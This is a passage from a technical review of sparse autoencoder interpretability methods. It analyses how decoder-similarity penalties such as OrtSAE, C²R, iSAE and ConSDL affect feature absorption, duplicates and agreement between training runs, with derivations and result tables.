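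The squared Gram penalty can reach its minimum even when the dictionary contains exact duplicates. For four atoms in a plane at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, the squared cosines of each atom with the other three add up to $\tfrac12 + 0 + \tfrac12 = 1$. If the atoms are instead two copies of $(1,0)$ and two of $(0,1)$, the sum for each atom is $1 + 0 + 0 = 1$. Both dictionaries have the lowest penalty possible for four atoms in two dimensions. In general, the penalty is lowest whenever the atoms cover all dimensions equally, even if every atom has a duplicate.

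### OrtSAE

In an early trial on a one-layer language model, posted on a web forum, a similarity penalty lowered the reconstruction score of an SAE with 8,192 latents from 0.846 to 0.828 at nearly the same L0. The trial was based on the proposal that a large loss of accuracy would be evidence against true features being nearly perpendicular. The loss was small, but the trial didn't test whether the penalty improved the latents.

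Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, made that test on larger models, before some of them wrote *Sanity Checks*. Their orthogonal SAE is a BatchTopK SAE with one more term in the loss. At each training step, the algorithm:

1. divides the $m$ atoms at random into $K$ chunks $C_1, \dots, C_K$ of equal size;
2. finds each atom's highest cosine with another atom in its chunk;
3. squares these cosines and averages them over the dictionary.

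As a formula, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i\in C_k}\Big(\max_{j\in C_k,\;j\ne i}\cos(d_i,d_j)\Big)^2,$$

and its weight in the loss is $\gamma$. Because only the nearest neighbour counts, duplicates are expensive. In the four-atom example with a single chunk, the penalty is 1 for the two pairs of copies and $\tfrac12$ for the evenly spaced atoms. An atom's opposite doesn't count as its neighbour, so the penalty leaves alone the opposite pairs that SAEs often learn for quantities that vary along a line.

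Comparing all pairs among 65,536 atoms takes about two billion cosines per step, while comparing only within eight chunks of 8,192 takes an eighth of that. Computing the penalty only on every fifth step, with five times the weight, gave nearly the same results. With this schedule, training took 361 minutes, compared with 325 for a plain BatchTopK SAE and 373 for a Matryoshka SAE.

The penalty acts only on the decoder. Zhang and Wang point out that similar encoder vectors need less attention because the usual objective already discourages latents that always fire together. However, decoder similarity is only a moderate guide to meaning, as its rank correlation with the similarity of the latents' written descriptions was 0.42.

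#### Results

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, eight chunks, $\gamma = 0.25$ and 500 million tokens of web text. At an L0 of 70, the absorption rate was 65% lower than with BatchTopK, and the composition rate was 15% lower. The composition rate is the share of the decoder vectors' variance that a meta-SAE with a quarter as many latents can explain. An atom's highest cosine similarity with any other atom was on average 2.7 times lower. Reconstruction was slightly worse, but the language model predicted text almost equally well from either SAE's reconstructions.

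Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and of Llama 3 8B, again with an L0 of 70. In the table, "bias removal" measures whether switching off a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting a profession. Higher scores are better.

| Model | SAE | Absorption | Composition | Mean nearest cosine | Bias removal | Variance explained |
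|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 0.371 | 0.527 | 0.549 | 0.144 | 0.784 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.220 | 0.490 | 0.354 | 0.308 | 0.843 |
| | OrtSAE | 0.095 | 0.340 | 0.112 | 0.322 | 0.836 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.015 | 0.349 | 0.148 | 0.385 | 0.811 |
| Llama 3 8B | ReLU | 0.490 | 0.413 | 0.517 | 0.060 | 0.704 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.148 | 0.461 | 0.327 | 0.103 | 0.769 |
| | OrtSAE | 0.070 | 0.316 | 0.107 | 0.151 | 0.762 |
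| | Matryoshka | 0.022 | 0.323 | 0.149 | 0.191 | 0.722 |

At layer 20, the penalty cut absorption by 57% on Gemma and 53% on Llama. Unexplained variance rose by only 3–4%, compared with about 20% for Matryoshka SAEs. But Matryoshka SAEs had far less absorption (one sixth of OrtSAE's rate on Gemma), even though their atoms were more similar to each other than OrtSAE's. The angles between atoms are therefore not the main reason Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption.

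Most of the other evidence, including the composition rate, also measures those angles. A meta-SAE with a quarter as many latents as there are atoms could copy a quarter of the atoms exactly and so explain about 25% of the variance, even if the atoms were random. OrtSAE's rates of 0.316 and 0.340 are not far above that. Korznikov and colleagues also found that 9% of OrtSAE's atoms had no counterpart with a cosine of 0.2 or more in the BatchTopK SAE, whereas only 1.5% of BatchTopK atoms lacked one in OrtSAE. They describe this as discovering more distinct features, but nearly 100% of random directions in 2,304 dimensions would also lack such a counterpart.

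The absorption rate, the bias removal test and the individual examples are more informative because they depend on what the latents do. One BatchTopK atom, whose latent fires only on "Queen", is almost exactly a weighted sum of two OrtSAE atoms, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles. Another, for "jaw", is a sum of atoms for "jaw", for the mouth and for the letters "aw". These are the decompositions one would hope for, but Korznikov and colleagues chose them from the cases where a few OrtSAE atoms reproduce the BatchTopK atom with a cosine above 0.95, so they don't show how often atoms decompose this way.

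The size of the effect at layer 12 is also uncertain. The headline cut of 0.17, or 65%, implies that absorption fell from about 0.26 to 0.09 with eight chunks. But when Korznikov and colleagues varied the number of chunks at the same layer and L0, they reported absorption rates from 0.15 with four chunks to 0.20 with 64, a cut of only 23–42% if the starting point was 0.26.

### Why the penalty shrinks absorption without removing it

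A small calculation shows what such a penalty can do about a hierarchy. It uses an L1 loss, as in the worked example of absorption, so it illustrates the mechanism but isn't a model of OrtSAE, which uses BatchTopK. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular parent and child features of strength 1, and let the child occur on a fraction $q$ of inputs, always with the parent. Keep $p$ as the parent atom, and tilt the child atom towards it by an angle $\theta$, giving $d_c = \cos\theta\,c + \sin\theta\,p$. The exact code for an input with both features is

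$$p + c = (1-\tan\theta)\,p + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\,d_c,$$

and its L1 norm is

$$1 + \frac{1-\sin\theta}{\cos\theta} \;\approx\; 2 - \theta \quad\text{for small }\theta.$$

The norm falls from 2 for the true atoms to 1.41 at 45°, where the parent latent stops firing and absorption is complete.

The cosine between the two atoms is $\sin\theta$. If each is the other's nearest neighbour and there is only one chunk, the pair contributes $2\gamma\sin^2\theta/m$ to the loss. For small angles, the part of the loss that depends on the tilt is therefore

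$$-\lambda q\,\theta + \frac{2\gamma}{m}\,\theta^2, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad \theta \approx \frac{\lambda q m}{4\gamma}.$$

The tilt reduces the rest of the loss in proportion to its size, while the penalty is proportional to its square, so a small enough tilt always lowers the total loss. Raising $\gamma$ makes the best tilt smaller but never zero, and the decoder vectors of children that occur more often keep more of the parent's direction.

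For larger tilts, the exact condition is $\sin\theta\cos\theta\,(1+\sin\theta) = \lambda qm/(4\gamma)$. The left side reaches 0.85 at 45°, so complete absorption remains the best solution whenever the right side is larger than that. Take $m = 65{,}536$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, as in OrtSAE, and $\lambda = 0.01$:

| Child occurs on | Best tilt | Cosine with the parent atom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 10,000 | 3.5° | 0.06 |
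| 1 input in 1,000 | 30° | 0.50 |
| more than 1 input in about 770 | 45° | 0.71 |

The absolute values depend on how strong the features are and how the training code averages the error, but the pattern doesn't. The penalty is an average over the dictionary, so every pair of decoder vectors has the same small weight, while the reduction in loss from absorption grows with the child feature's frequency.

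Applying the penalty only within random chunks weakens it further. With eight chunks, a parent and child share a chunk on only one step in eight, so the average penalty on their similarity is an eighth as large and the best small tilt is eight times as large. This is consistent with the experiment that varied the number of chunks, where the mean nearest cosine rose from 0.10 with four chunks to 0.20 with 64.

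A BatchTopK SAE has no L1 penalty. But as in *Sparse but Wrong*, a tilt still lowers the error on inputs where the child latent fires and the parent latent is needed but not selected. If this happens on a fraction $q'$ of inputs, a small tilt lowers the average error by $2q'\theta$, and the best small tilt is $q'm/(2\gamma)$.

The forum proposal penalised the cosine itself instead of its square. The pair would then contribute about $2\gamma\theta/m$, which exceeds the saving $\lambda q\theta$ for every child with a frequency $q$ below $2\gamma/(\lambda m)$, so the best tilt for those children is zero. But the pressure doesn't weaken as the atoms move apart, so it would also act at full strength on the slight overlaps that no large dictionary can avoid.

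None of these penalties does much to reduce absorption when the decoder vectors involved already have a low cosine similarity. The decoder vector for "short" had a cosine of about 0.07 with that of the general "starts with S" latent, below the average cosine between nearest neighbours after OrtSAE training. OrtSAE's lower absorption rate therefore probably comes from latents that contained more of the letter direction, or from an indirect effect of the penalty on which features the SAE learns.

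One related penalty does not discourage absorption. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an SAE that penalises its top-level latents for every inner product between one latent's encoder vector and another's decoder vector. The penalty is meant to prevent redundancy, such as several latents for "dog", and it does apply to two latents with the same decoder vector. It is zero for the absorbed dictionary, whose encoder vectors are $p-c$ and $\sqrt2\,c$ and whose decoder vectors are $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, because each encoder vector is orthogonal to the other latent's decoder vector.

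### When the true features are similar

The same arithmetic works against accurate atoms. Suppose that two true features have cosine $\rho$ and that each occurs alone on a fraction $q$ of inputs. If both atoms rotate away from each other by a small angle $\varphi$, and one latent fires at a time, the squared error grows by $2q\varphi^2$. The penalty falls in proportion to $\varphi$, so some rotation always lowers the loss. The best amount is

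$$\varphi \approx \frac{2\gamma\,\rho\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{q\,m}.$$

Here the frequency is in the denominator. With $\rho = 0.5$ and the same $m$ and $\gamma$ as before, features that occur once in 10,000 inputs end up with atoms at a cosine of 0.45, close to the correct 0.5. Features that occur once in 100,000 inputs end up at 0.21. A uniform penalty therefore does least to prevent the absorption of common children and most to separate rare features that really are similar. *C2R* also warns that such a penalty can push rare latents away from valid directions before they have settled.

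Some image classifiers use text descriptions of the classes. *SoC* (2026) examines a method that forces the text vectors of all classes to be perpendicular. The method separates "annual crop land" from "permanent crop land" more forcefully than it separates unrelated classes, because its squared penalty is steepest for the most similar pairs. The classifier then becomes overconfident on these similar classes. Perpendicular vectors help in many other cases, but here they misrepresent a similarity that is present in the images.

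Ordinary SAEs can also fail when the true features are similar. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a synthetic test with 1,024 true atoms in 256 dimensions, 16 of them active at a time. Each atom combined its own direction with one shared by all atoms. When the typical cosine similarity between atoms was 0.9, more than 95% of the latents in standard SAEs died. When the directions were independent, all the methods did well.

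A coherence penalty would push an SAE on those data towards a different description, with one latent for the common direction and one for the remaining part of each atom. An input with 16 active features would then need 17 latents instead of 16, and the reconstruction could still be exact. This description is better if the common direction is itself a feature, such as punctuation in the atoms for commas and periods. If the model just has 1,024 similar features, the description is wrong, and every code includes a latent for a feature that doesn't exist. Both descriptions fit the data about equally well, so using the penalty amounts to assuming that the common direction is a feature.

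### Low similarity in random dictionaries

OrtSAE's mean nearest cosine is close to that of random directions, which would be about 0.09 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and 0.07 in Llama's 4,096. Low similarity alone doesn't show that features are good, because the frozen random decoders in *Sanity Checks* also had low similarity.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, make the comparison precise. They read each feature from an activation by taking an inner product with a vector $g_i$, scaled so that $\langle g_i, d_i\rangle = 1$. The unwanted contribution of another atom $d_j$ is then $\langle g_i, d_j\rangle$. For the best choice of $g_i$, the squared contributions of all the other atoms add up to

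$$\frac{1}{h_i} - 1, \qquad h_i = d_i^\top (DD^\top)^{-1} d_i.$$

The atom's leverage, $h_i$, is low if the atom lies in directions that many others share. The leverages always add up to $n$, so average interference is lowest when they are all equal. This minimum is the square of the Welch bound.

Random dictionaries came within 0.05% of the minimum interference at every size that Borobia and colleagues tried. The group also measured 40 published matrices, comprising 24 SAE decoders and 16 weight matrices from inside a language model. All had more interference than a random dictionary of the same shape, exceeding the minimum by 0.6% to 20%. SAE training by itself doesn't cause the excess, since SAEs trained by the same recipe on ten layers of a copy of SmolLM2-135M, a small model, with random weights were within 0.7% of the minimum.

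The atoms therefore crowd together because of what the language model has learned. Its features may be similar, or it may have learned hierarchies and correlations that lead SAEs to absorb and combine features. The measurement can't separate these explanations, and a penalty that restores random geometry removes the crowding in either case.

Reaching the minimum doesn't rule out duplicates either. Borobia and colleagues point out that a dictionary made of several copies of one perpendicular basis reaches it exactly, although no method could tell which copy of an atom is active. This extends the four-atom example to any size. A high nearest cosine would reveal the copies, but a low one wouldn't show whether the directions are those of real features.

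### Changing the model to suit the dictionary

OrtSAE leaves the language model as it is. Miller and colleagues changed the model as well, because they wanted features that one can edit without disturbing the others. They started from a public TopK SAE with 65,536 latents, 20 of them active on each token, and proceeded in two steps:

1. They fine-tuned the SAE on solutions to mathematics problems, adding $\lambda$ times the sum of squared cosines to the loss. To save computation, each step used only 1,024 randomly drawn atoms.
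2. They froze the decoder and inserted the SAE after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, so that everything the later layers received had passed through it. They then fine-tuned the model's attention layers and the rest of the SAE around the fixed atoms.

Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, didn't differ significantly between $\lambda$ values of 0, $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. To test editing, the group found 12 latents for men's first names and replaced one name's latent with another's while the model solved a problem. Across 3,960 combinations of names and problems, the new name appeared in the solution 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The swap left the arithmetic intact, but the answers never depended on the name.

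Other measures of side effects are less clear. Edited solutions shared 76.3% of their wording with the unedited ones when there was no penalty, 77.3% with the strongest penalty, and 74.6% and 73.0% with the two weaker penalties. The overlap between the latents that fired during the edited and unedited solutions followed the same pattern.

The group's theorem doesn't explain the improvement well. It bounds the effect of an edit by a quantity that includes the sum of the squared cosines between the edited atom and all the others. For a dictionary of this shape, that sum averages at least 27.4, and it is about 28.4 for random atoms, so no penalty can make the bound small. The theorem also assumes that every latent's inner product with the activation is used, whereas TopK keeps only 20. The penalty is the classical sum of squares, so it spreads the atoms evenly over the dimensions but doesn't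 necessarily separate duplicates. Any two given atoms are also in the same random sample on only about one step in 4,000.

The experiment also addresses a different question from OrtSAE's. If the original model held two names in similar directions, moving their atoms apart would make the dictionary less accurate for that model. Here, the model's later layers could learn to use the new directions during fine-tuning. The unchanged accuracy shows that Gemma 2 2B can solve these problems with less similar feature directions. It doesn't show that the model's features were this dissimilar before fine-tuning, or that an SAE trained with the penalty would have found those original features.

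## Training experiments whose penalty depends on which latents fire

OrtSAE's penalty depends only on the decoder. It therefore penalises two near-copies that fire on the same inputs in the same way as two accurate atoms for related features that never occur together, and it gives a latent that fires once in a million tokens as much weight as one that fires on every tenth. Three methods from 2026 use the code to separate such cases. *C2R* weights the similarity of neighbouring atoms by how strongly their latents fire over a batch of inputs. In their identifiable SAE (iSAE), Nelson and colleagues penalise similarity only within a small set of latents likely to fire on a given input. Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), from *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026), includes a penalty that applies only to atoms that fire on the same input.

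### C²R: similarity weighted by activity

Take a parent feature $p$ of strength $a$ and a perpendicular child feature $c$ of strength $b$, where the child occurs only with the parent. *C2R* describes absorption by the fraction $\alpha$ of the parent's strength that the child latent takes over:

$$ap + bc = (1-\alpha)a\,p + \sqrt{\alpha^2a^2+b^2}\;d_\alpha, \qquad d_\alpha = \frac{\alpha a\,p + b\,c}{\sqrt{\alpha^2a^2+b^2}}.$$

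The dictionary is the true one at $\alpha = 0$, and absorption is complete at $\alpha = 1$. (The paper's printed formula for $d_\alpha$ is reversed and gives the parent itself at $\alpha = 0$. The formula here follows from the activations the paper lists.) A single atom $d_\alpha$ can work for every input only if the ratio of $a$ to $b$ is constant.

According to a lemma in the paper, L1 and TopK both favour absorption. For L1, this is the earlier calculation in other coordinates, with the norm $(1-\alpha)a + \sqrt{\alpha^2a^2+b^2}$ falling steadily as $\alpha$ rises. The proof for TopK compares only $\alpha = 0$, where an input with both features needs two latents, and $\alpha = 1$, where it needs one. At values in between, both latents still fire, so an exact code uses no fewer latents until absorption is complete.

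The proposed remedy penalizes each latent's activations over a whole batch. Let $z_j$ be the vector of latent $j$'s activations on all the inputs in the batch. The penalty for a pair of latents is $\|z_1\|_2 + \|z_2\|_2$. Suppose two duplicates fire on different inputs, and each accounts for half of a feature's total squared activation. Each then has a norm $1/\sqrt2$ times that of a single latent that represents the feature on every input, so the pair's penalty is 41% higher. The L1 penalty and the number of active latents per input are the same in both cases.

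How much absorption this pair penalty removes depends on three sums of squared strengths. Let $A$ be the parent's sum over inputs without the child, $B$ the parent's sum over inputs with the child, and $C$ the child's own sum. The penalty is

$$P(\alpha) = \sqrt{A + (1-\alpha)^2B} + \sqrt{C + \alpha^2B}.$$

The two terms are the lengths of the plane vectors $(\sqrt A, (1-\alpha)\sqrt B)$ and $(\sqrt C, \alpha\sqrt B)$. These vectors always add up to $(\sqrt A+\sqrt C, \sqrt B)$, so their total length is smallest when they point the same way. That happens when $\alpha/(1-\alpha) = \sqrt{C/A}$, or

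$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/C}}.$$

*C2R* offers a guarantee against absorption whenever $\alpha$ is at or above this value, and reports that 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs in trained SAEs meet the condition. But the pair penalty is lowest at this value, so it doesn't push $\alpha$ all the way to zero. At the median ratio $A/C = 81.56$, the minimum is at $\alpha \approx 0.10$, where the child latent still carries a tenth of the parent's strength. If the parent rarely occurs alone, $C$ can exceed $A$, and the absorbed dictionary then has a lower penalty than the true one.

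The loss used in training multiplies the pair penalty by a measure of similarity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C²R}} = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \rho_i^2\,\big(\|z_i\|_2 + \|z_{n(i)}\|_2\big).$$

Here $n(i)$ is the latent whose atom is most similar to $d_i$, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine between the two atoms, or zero if that cosine is negative. This is OrtSAE's penalty with each squared cosine multiplied by the activity of the two latents, and it uses OrtSAE's shortcuts for saving computation. The loss adds up the two latents' norms separately, so it does not depend on whether they fire on the same input, although the abstract of *C2R* describes it as penalising the co-activation of similar latents. It therefore also applies to a parent latent that is silent whenever its child fires.

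The factor $\rho_i^2$ moves the optimum. For perpendicular features, it is zero at $\alpha=0$, so the full loss is lowest at the true dictionary. Near that point, however, the factor grows only with the square of $\alpha$, while the reduction in L1 norm grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so some sharing remains, as with OrtSAE.

Weighting by activity does help rare features. OrtSAE's penalty rotates accurate but similar atoms apart by an angle proportional to $1/q$, where $q$ is the frequency of each feature. If a feature occurs many times in every batch, its latent's norm is proportional to $\sqrt q$, so under C²R the angle is proportional to $1/\sqrt q$ and grows more slowly as features get rarer. If a feature is missing from most batches, its latent's average norm is proportional to $q$, and the angle no longer depends on frequency. With batches of 2,048 tokens, this second case applies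 to features that occur much less often than once in 2,000 tokens. This account is consistent with the share of dead latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which was 4.6% for OrtSAE and 0.9% for C²R.

#### Results against OrtSAE and Matryoshka

The SAEs had 65,536 latents, and the table gives results at an L0 of 100. The results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 500 million tokens of OpenWebText are averages of five runs.

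| Setting | Absorption: BatchTopK | OrtSAE | C²R | Matryoshka | Mean nearest cosine: OrtSAE | C²R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.191 | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.036 | 0.104 | 0.099 |
| Same, 1 billion tokens | 0.215 | 0.106 | 0.065 | 0.024 | 0.105 | 0.087 |
| Same, other training text | 0.192 | 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.105 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.109 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.100 | 0.078 |
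| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.041 | 0.035 | 0.120 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.095 | 0.068 |

C²R had less absorption than OrtSAE in every setting, but the activity weighting may not be the reason. In the first row, the two methods had almost the same mean nearest cosine, and their confidence intervals for absorption overlap ($0.082\pm0.020$ for OrtSAE and $0.066\pm0.019$ for C²R). In the other rows, C²R's mean nearest cosine was 17–32% lower than OrtSAE's, so it may have applied a stronger penalty. On Gemma, it fell below 0.09, the value for random directions. A fair test would compare the two methods at the same mean nearest cosine.

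Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption everywhere except on Qwen3-8B, where there was hardly any to remove. *C2R* sets them aside because they reconstruct less accurately. Matryoshka matched or nearly matched C²R on the paper's score for how well an SAE preserves the language model's output distribution, with 0.960 against 0.963 at layer 12 and 0.973 for both at layer 20. Matryoshka did slightly better than C²R at removing a misleading cue from a classifier, scoring 0.117 against 0.105, while OrtSAE scored 0.086 and BatchTopK 0.035.

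The evidence on splitting is thin. The measure is the average number of latents per first letter, taken over only 26 letters. In the ablation runs, C²R lowered this average from 1.115 to 1.077, or from 29 latents in total to 28.

In a sweep over the penalty's weight, similarity and absorption fell at different rates. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 halved the mean nearest cosine, from 0.33 to 0.17, but reduced absorption by only a third. At a weight of 5, the default, both were 70% lower than without the penalty. At 10, absorption fell further, to 0.043, but the output score dropped to 0.952.

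Two ablations show that absorption can decrease while atoms become more alike. Applying the penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours lowered absorption to 0.026, compared with 0.059 for C²R, but the mean nearest cosine rose to 0.57, compared with 0.33 for an SAE with no penalty. Dropping the similarity factor $\rho_i^2$ gave an absorption rate of 0.052 and a cosine of 0.43, and the output score fell sharply, to 0.844. However, the absorption rate counts only missed words, so latents that merge and then fire too widely would also score well on it.

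### iSAE: similarity within likely supports

Nelson and colleagues had a different fault in mind, the disagreement between training runs. Their near-identifiability theorem requires every set of atoms that arises from two inputs to be nearly perpendicular, and their penalty is an attempt to bring this about. It is the measure of average coherence that accompanies the theorem, computed for a set $S$ of latents with the Gram matrix $G_S$:

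$$R(S) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(G_S^2)}{|S|} - 1 = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{i,j\in S\\ i\neq j}}\cos^2(d_i,d_j).$$

Subtracting 1 removes the contribution of the diagonal entries of $G_S$, which leaves the sum of squared cosines between distinct atoms, divided by the size of the set. This is the old Gram penalty from signal processing, applied to a few dozen atoms at a time. It penalises a pair only when both atoms are in the set, so pairs that often appear together are penalised more often.

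In the theorem, $S$ is the union of the supports of two independent inputs. Finding this union for every pair of inputs would take too much computation, so the training code instead uses the $2k$ latents with the largest absolute encoder scores on a single input. These are the $k$ latents that fire and the $k$ that come closest to firing. Nelson and colleagues reason that the latents that nearly fire tend to be those most easily confused with the active latents.

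iSAE also replaces TopK with AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ scores largest in absolute value together with their signs. One latent can then represent both directions along a line, and the dictionary doesn't need opposite pairs. The fair comparison for the penalty is therefore with an AbsTopK SAE that lacks it.

To measure agreement, the group trained several SAEs with different seeds and matched their atoms one to one. For each input, they divided the number of matched latents that fire in both runs by the number that fire in either. They did this for the SAEs' own codes and for codes that orthogonal matching pursuit finds with the same dictionaries. All the SAEs have 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions, and the synthetic data also have 4,096 true atoms.

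| Data | SAE | $R(S)$ | Atom similarity between runs | Overlap, SAE's codes | Overlap, solver's codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random atoms | AbsTopK | 0.106 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| | iSAE | 0.101 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic, clustered atoms | AbsTopK | 0.229 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 |
| | iSAE | 0.095 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
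| | AbsTopK | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| | iSAE | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |

When the true atoms were random, the unpenalised SAE already reached an $R(S)$ of about $79/768 \approx 0.10$, the value for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, so the penalty had nothing to correct. An ordinary TopK SAE did very badly on these data, with an overlap of 0.113. This was almost unavoidable, because the true coefficients take both signs and a code without negative values would need twice as many latents.

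With clustered atoms, the penalty improved every measure of agreement but may have made the dictionary less accurate. Runs can agree even when the penalty distorts the dictionary, if it does so in the same way each time. A version of iSAE with a stronger encoder, which refines the code in five steps, reconstructed the same data far better than the single-pass version (an error of 0.04 instead of 0.32) and agreed better between runs, yet its $R(S)$ was 0.230, compared with 0.095 for the single-pass version. The true atoms are probably about as similar to each other as those the stronger encoder learned, in which case the single-pass iSAE made its atoms too distinct.

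On Pythia-160M, the penalty raised the overlap of the solver's codes from 0.398 to 0.472, as one would expect if less similar atoms leave the solver fewer alternatives. But it lowered the overlap of the SAE's own codes from 0.631 to 0.526. Of the 40 latents active per token, two runs shared about 28 with the penalty, down from about 31 without it. The atoms also agreed slightly less. People who use an SAE read the encoder's codes, so the penalty reduced the agreement that matters to them. On DINOv2, an image model, the penalty raised the overlap of the SAE's codes from 0.524 to 0.585.

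The five-step encoder brought the overlap close to 1 on the synthetic data with random atoms but reduced it to 0.375 on Pythia-160M, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different places on different runs.

Two tests of usefulness give the penalty modest support. iSAE did better than AbsTopK at removing a misleading cue (0.348 against 0.330) and at changing one concept without affecting others (0.043 against 0.031), but plain TopK equalled or beat it on both. Nobody has measured iSAE's absorption. *C2R* measured an absorption rate of 0.141 for an AbsTopK SAE without the iSAE penalty on Gemma 2 2B, against 0.268 for TopK. Adding the C²R penalty lowered the AbsTopK rate to 0.085.

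### ConSDL: only atoms that fire together

ConSDL has no encoder. For each batch, Choi and colleagues alternate between finding codes and improving the dictionary:

1. They solve the L1 sparse coding problem for each input with 30 steps of FISTA, a standard iterative method, allowing no negative coefficients.
2. They keep the atoms that the solver selected and refit their coefficients without the L1 penalty, which undoes the shrinkage.
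3. For each active atom, they find the most similar atom that is active on the same input. If the cosine $s$ between the two exceeds a margin $\mu$, the pair enters the penalty.
4. They hold the codes and the chosen pairs fixed and update the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error plus the penalty.

The main text gives the penalty for a pair as $(s-\mu)^2$, but the training code uses

$$-\log\!\left[1-\frac{1}{1+\delta}\Big(\frac{s-\mu}{1-\mu}\Big)^2\right],$$

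where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that keeps the value finite. The difference matters for near-copies. If two atoms are an angle $\theta$ apart, a squared cosine pushes them apart with a force of $2\cos\theta\sin\theta$, which vanishes as they become identical. At 1° it is only 0.035. With a margin of zero and negligible $\delta$, the logarithmic form gives $2\cos\theta/\sin\theta$, or about 115 at the same angle. ConSDL also averages only over the pairs above the margin, so the last few offenders in a dictionary get the full weight of the penalty. In OrtSAE and C²R, their share shrinks as the dictionary grows.

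#### Synthetic data

The group tested ConSDL in 16 settings, with 3,072 to 12,288 random true atoms in 768 dimensions and about 60 atoms active at a time. Atoms were either equally common or followed one of three increasingly unequal frequency distributions. The table gives the average cosine between learned and true atoms for the smallest and largest numbers of atoms, each with equal and with the most unequal frequencies.

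| True atoms | Frequencies | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka | iSAE | ConSDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | Equal | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 3,072 | Most unequal | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 12,288 | Equal | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| 12,288 | Most unequal | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.92 |

ConSDL stayed at 0.92 or above in all 16 settings, and its coefficients correlated with the true ones at 0.90 or above. The other methods fell close to chance in the hardest settings. ConSDL's success there means the data determine the atoms even where SAEs fail to find them. Applying a better solver afterwards doesn't repair the SAEs' failure. Running FISTA with the decoder held fixed raised the correlation of a ReLU SAE's coefficients from 0.83 to 0.98 for 3,072 equally common atoms, but the correlation stayed at 0.02 for a TopK SAE trained on 12,288 atoms.

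These conditions favor a coherence penalty. The true atoms are almost perpendicular, so pushing learned atoms apart can't do much harm. Each atom is also active independently of the others, so there are no hierarchies and therefore no absorption.

The main text of Choi and colleagues attributes the iSAE in this comparison to Hindupur and colleagues, but the appendix describes AbsTopK with the restricted isometry penalty at a weight of 0.1, which is the model of Nelson and colleagues with the single-pass encoder. Its coefficients scored poorly even when its atoms were good, with a correlation of 0.36 in the easiest setting. An AbsTopK latent may learn the opposite of a true atom and use negative coefficients. Nelson and colleagues align the signs before comparing codes, but Choi and colleagues don't mention doing so, which may explain part of the low score.

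#### Language models

On real activations, Choi and colleagues measured agreement between runs, as the average cosine of matched atoms and the average correlation of their coefficients. They report improvements of 17.6% and 35.9% over the average of six SAE methods. Those figures include two image models and some weak baselines. For the two language models, averaged over nine combinations of width and L0, the gains are smaller:

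| Model | Measure | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka | ConSDL | ConSDL against the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Atoms | – | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.85 | −0.8% |
| | Coefficients | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.77 | +1.1% |
| GPT-2 small | Atoms | – | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.88 | +2.3% |
| | Coefficients | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.82 | +9.6% |

ConSDL does well on both measures and avoids duplicates, which no single baseline does. It did about as well as the SAEs in probing tests with one or five latents. With 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, it took about ten times as long to train per token as TopK and 22 times as long to encode.

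The ablation shows how much the penalty contributes. These dictionaries have 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M and an L0 between 108 and 133.

| Version | Atoms | Coefficients | Duplicates | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding only | 0.29 | 0.17 | 2,144 | 9,767 |
| With refitting | 0.84 | 0.73 | 3,191 | 0 |
| With the penalty | 0.30 | 0.16 | 239 | 8,652 |
| With both | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

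Refitting accounts for nearly all of the agreement. Removing the penalty from the full method raised both scores but added over 3,000 duplicates. Duplicates inflate the scores because a feature that every run learns well counts once for each copy. Merging all atoms with a cosine above 0.6 removed 29% of the unpenalised dictionary and lowered its atom score from 0.84 to 0.79, slightly below the full method's 0.81. The synthetic experiments contain a more extreme case, in which matching pursuit SAEs with 12,288 atoms and the most unequal frequencies had over 2,000 duplicates and an average cosine of 0.60 with each other but only 0.19 with the true atoms.

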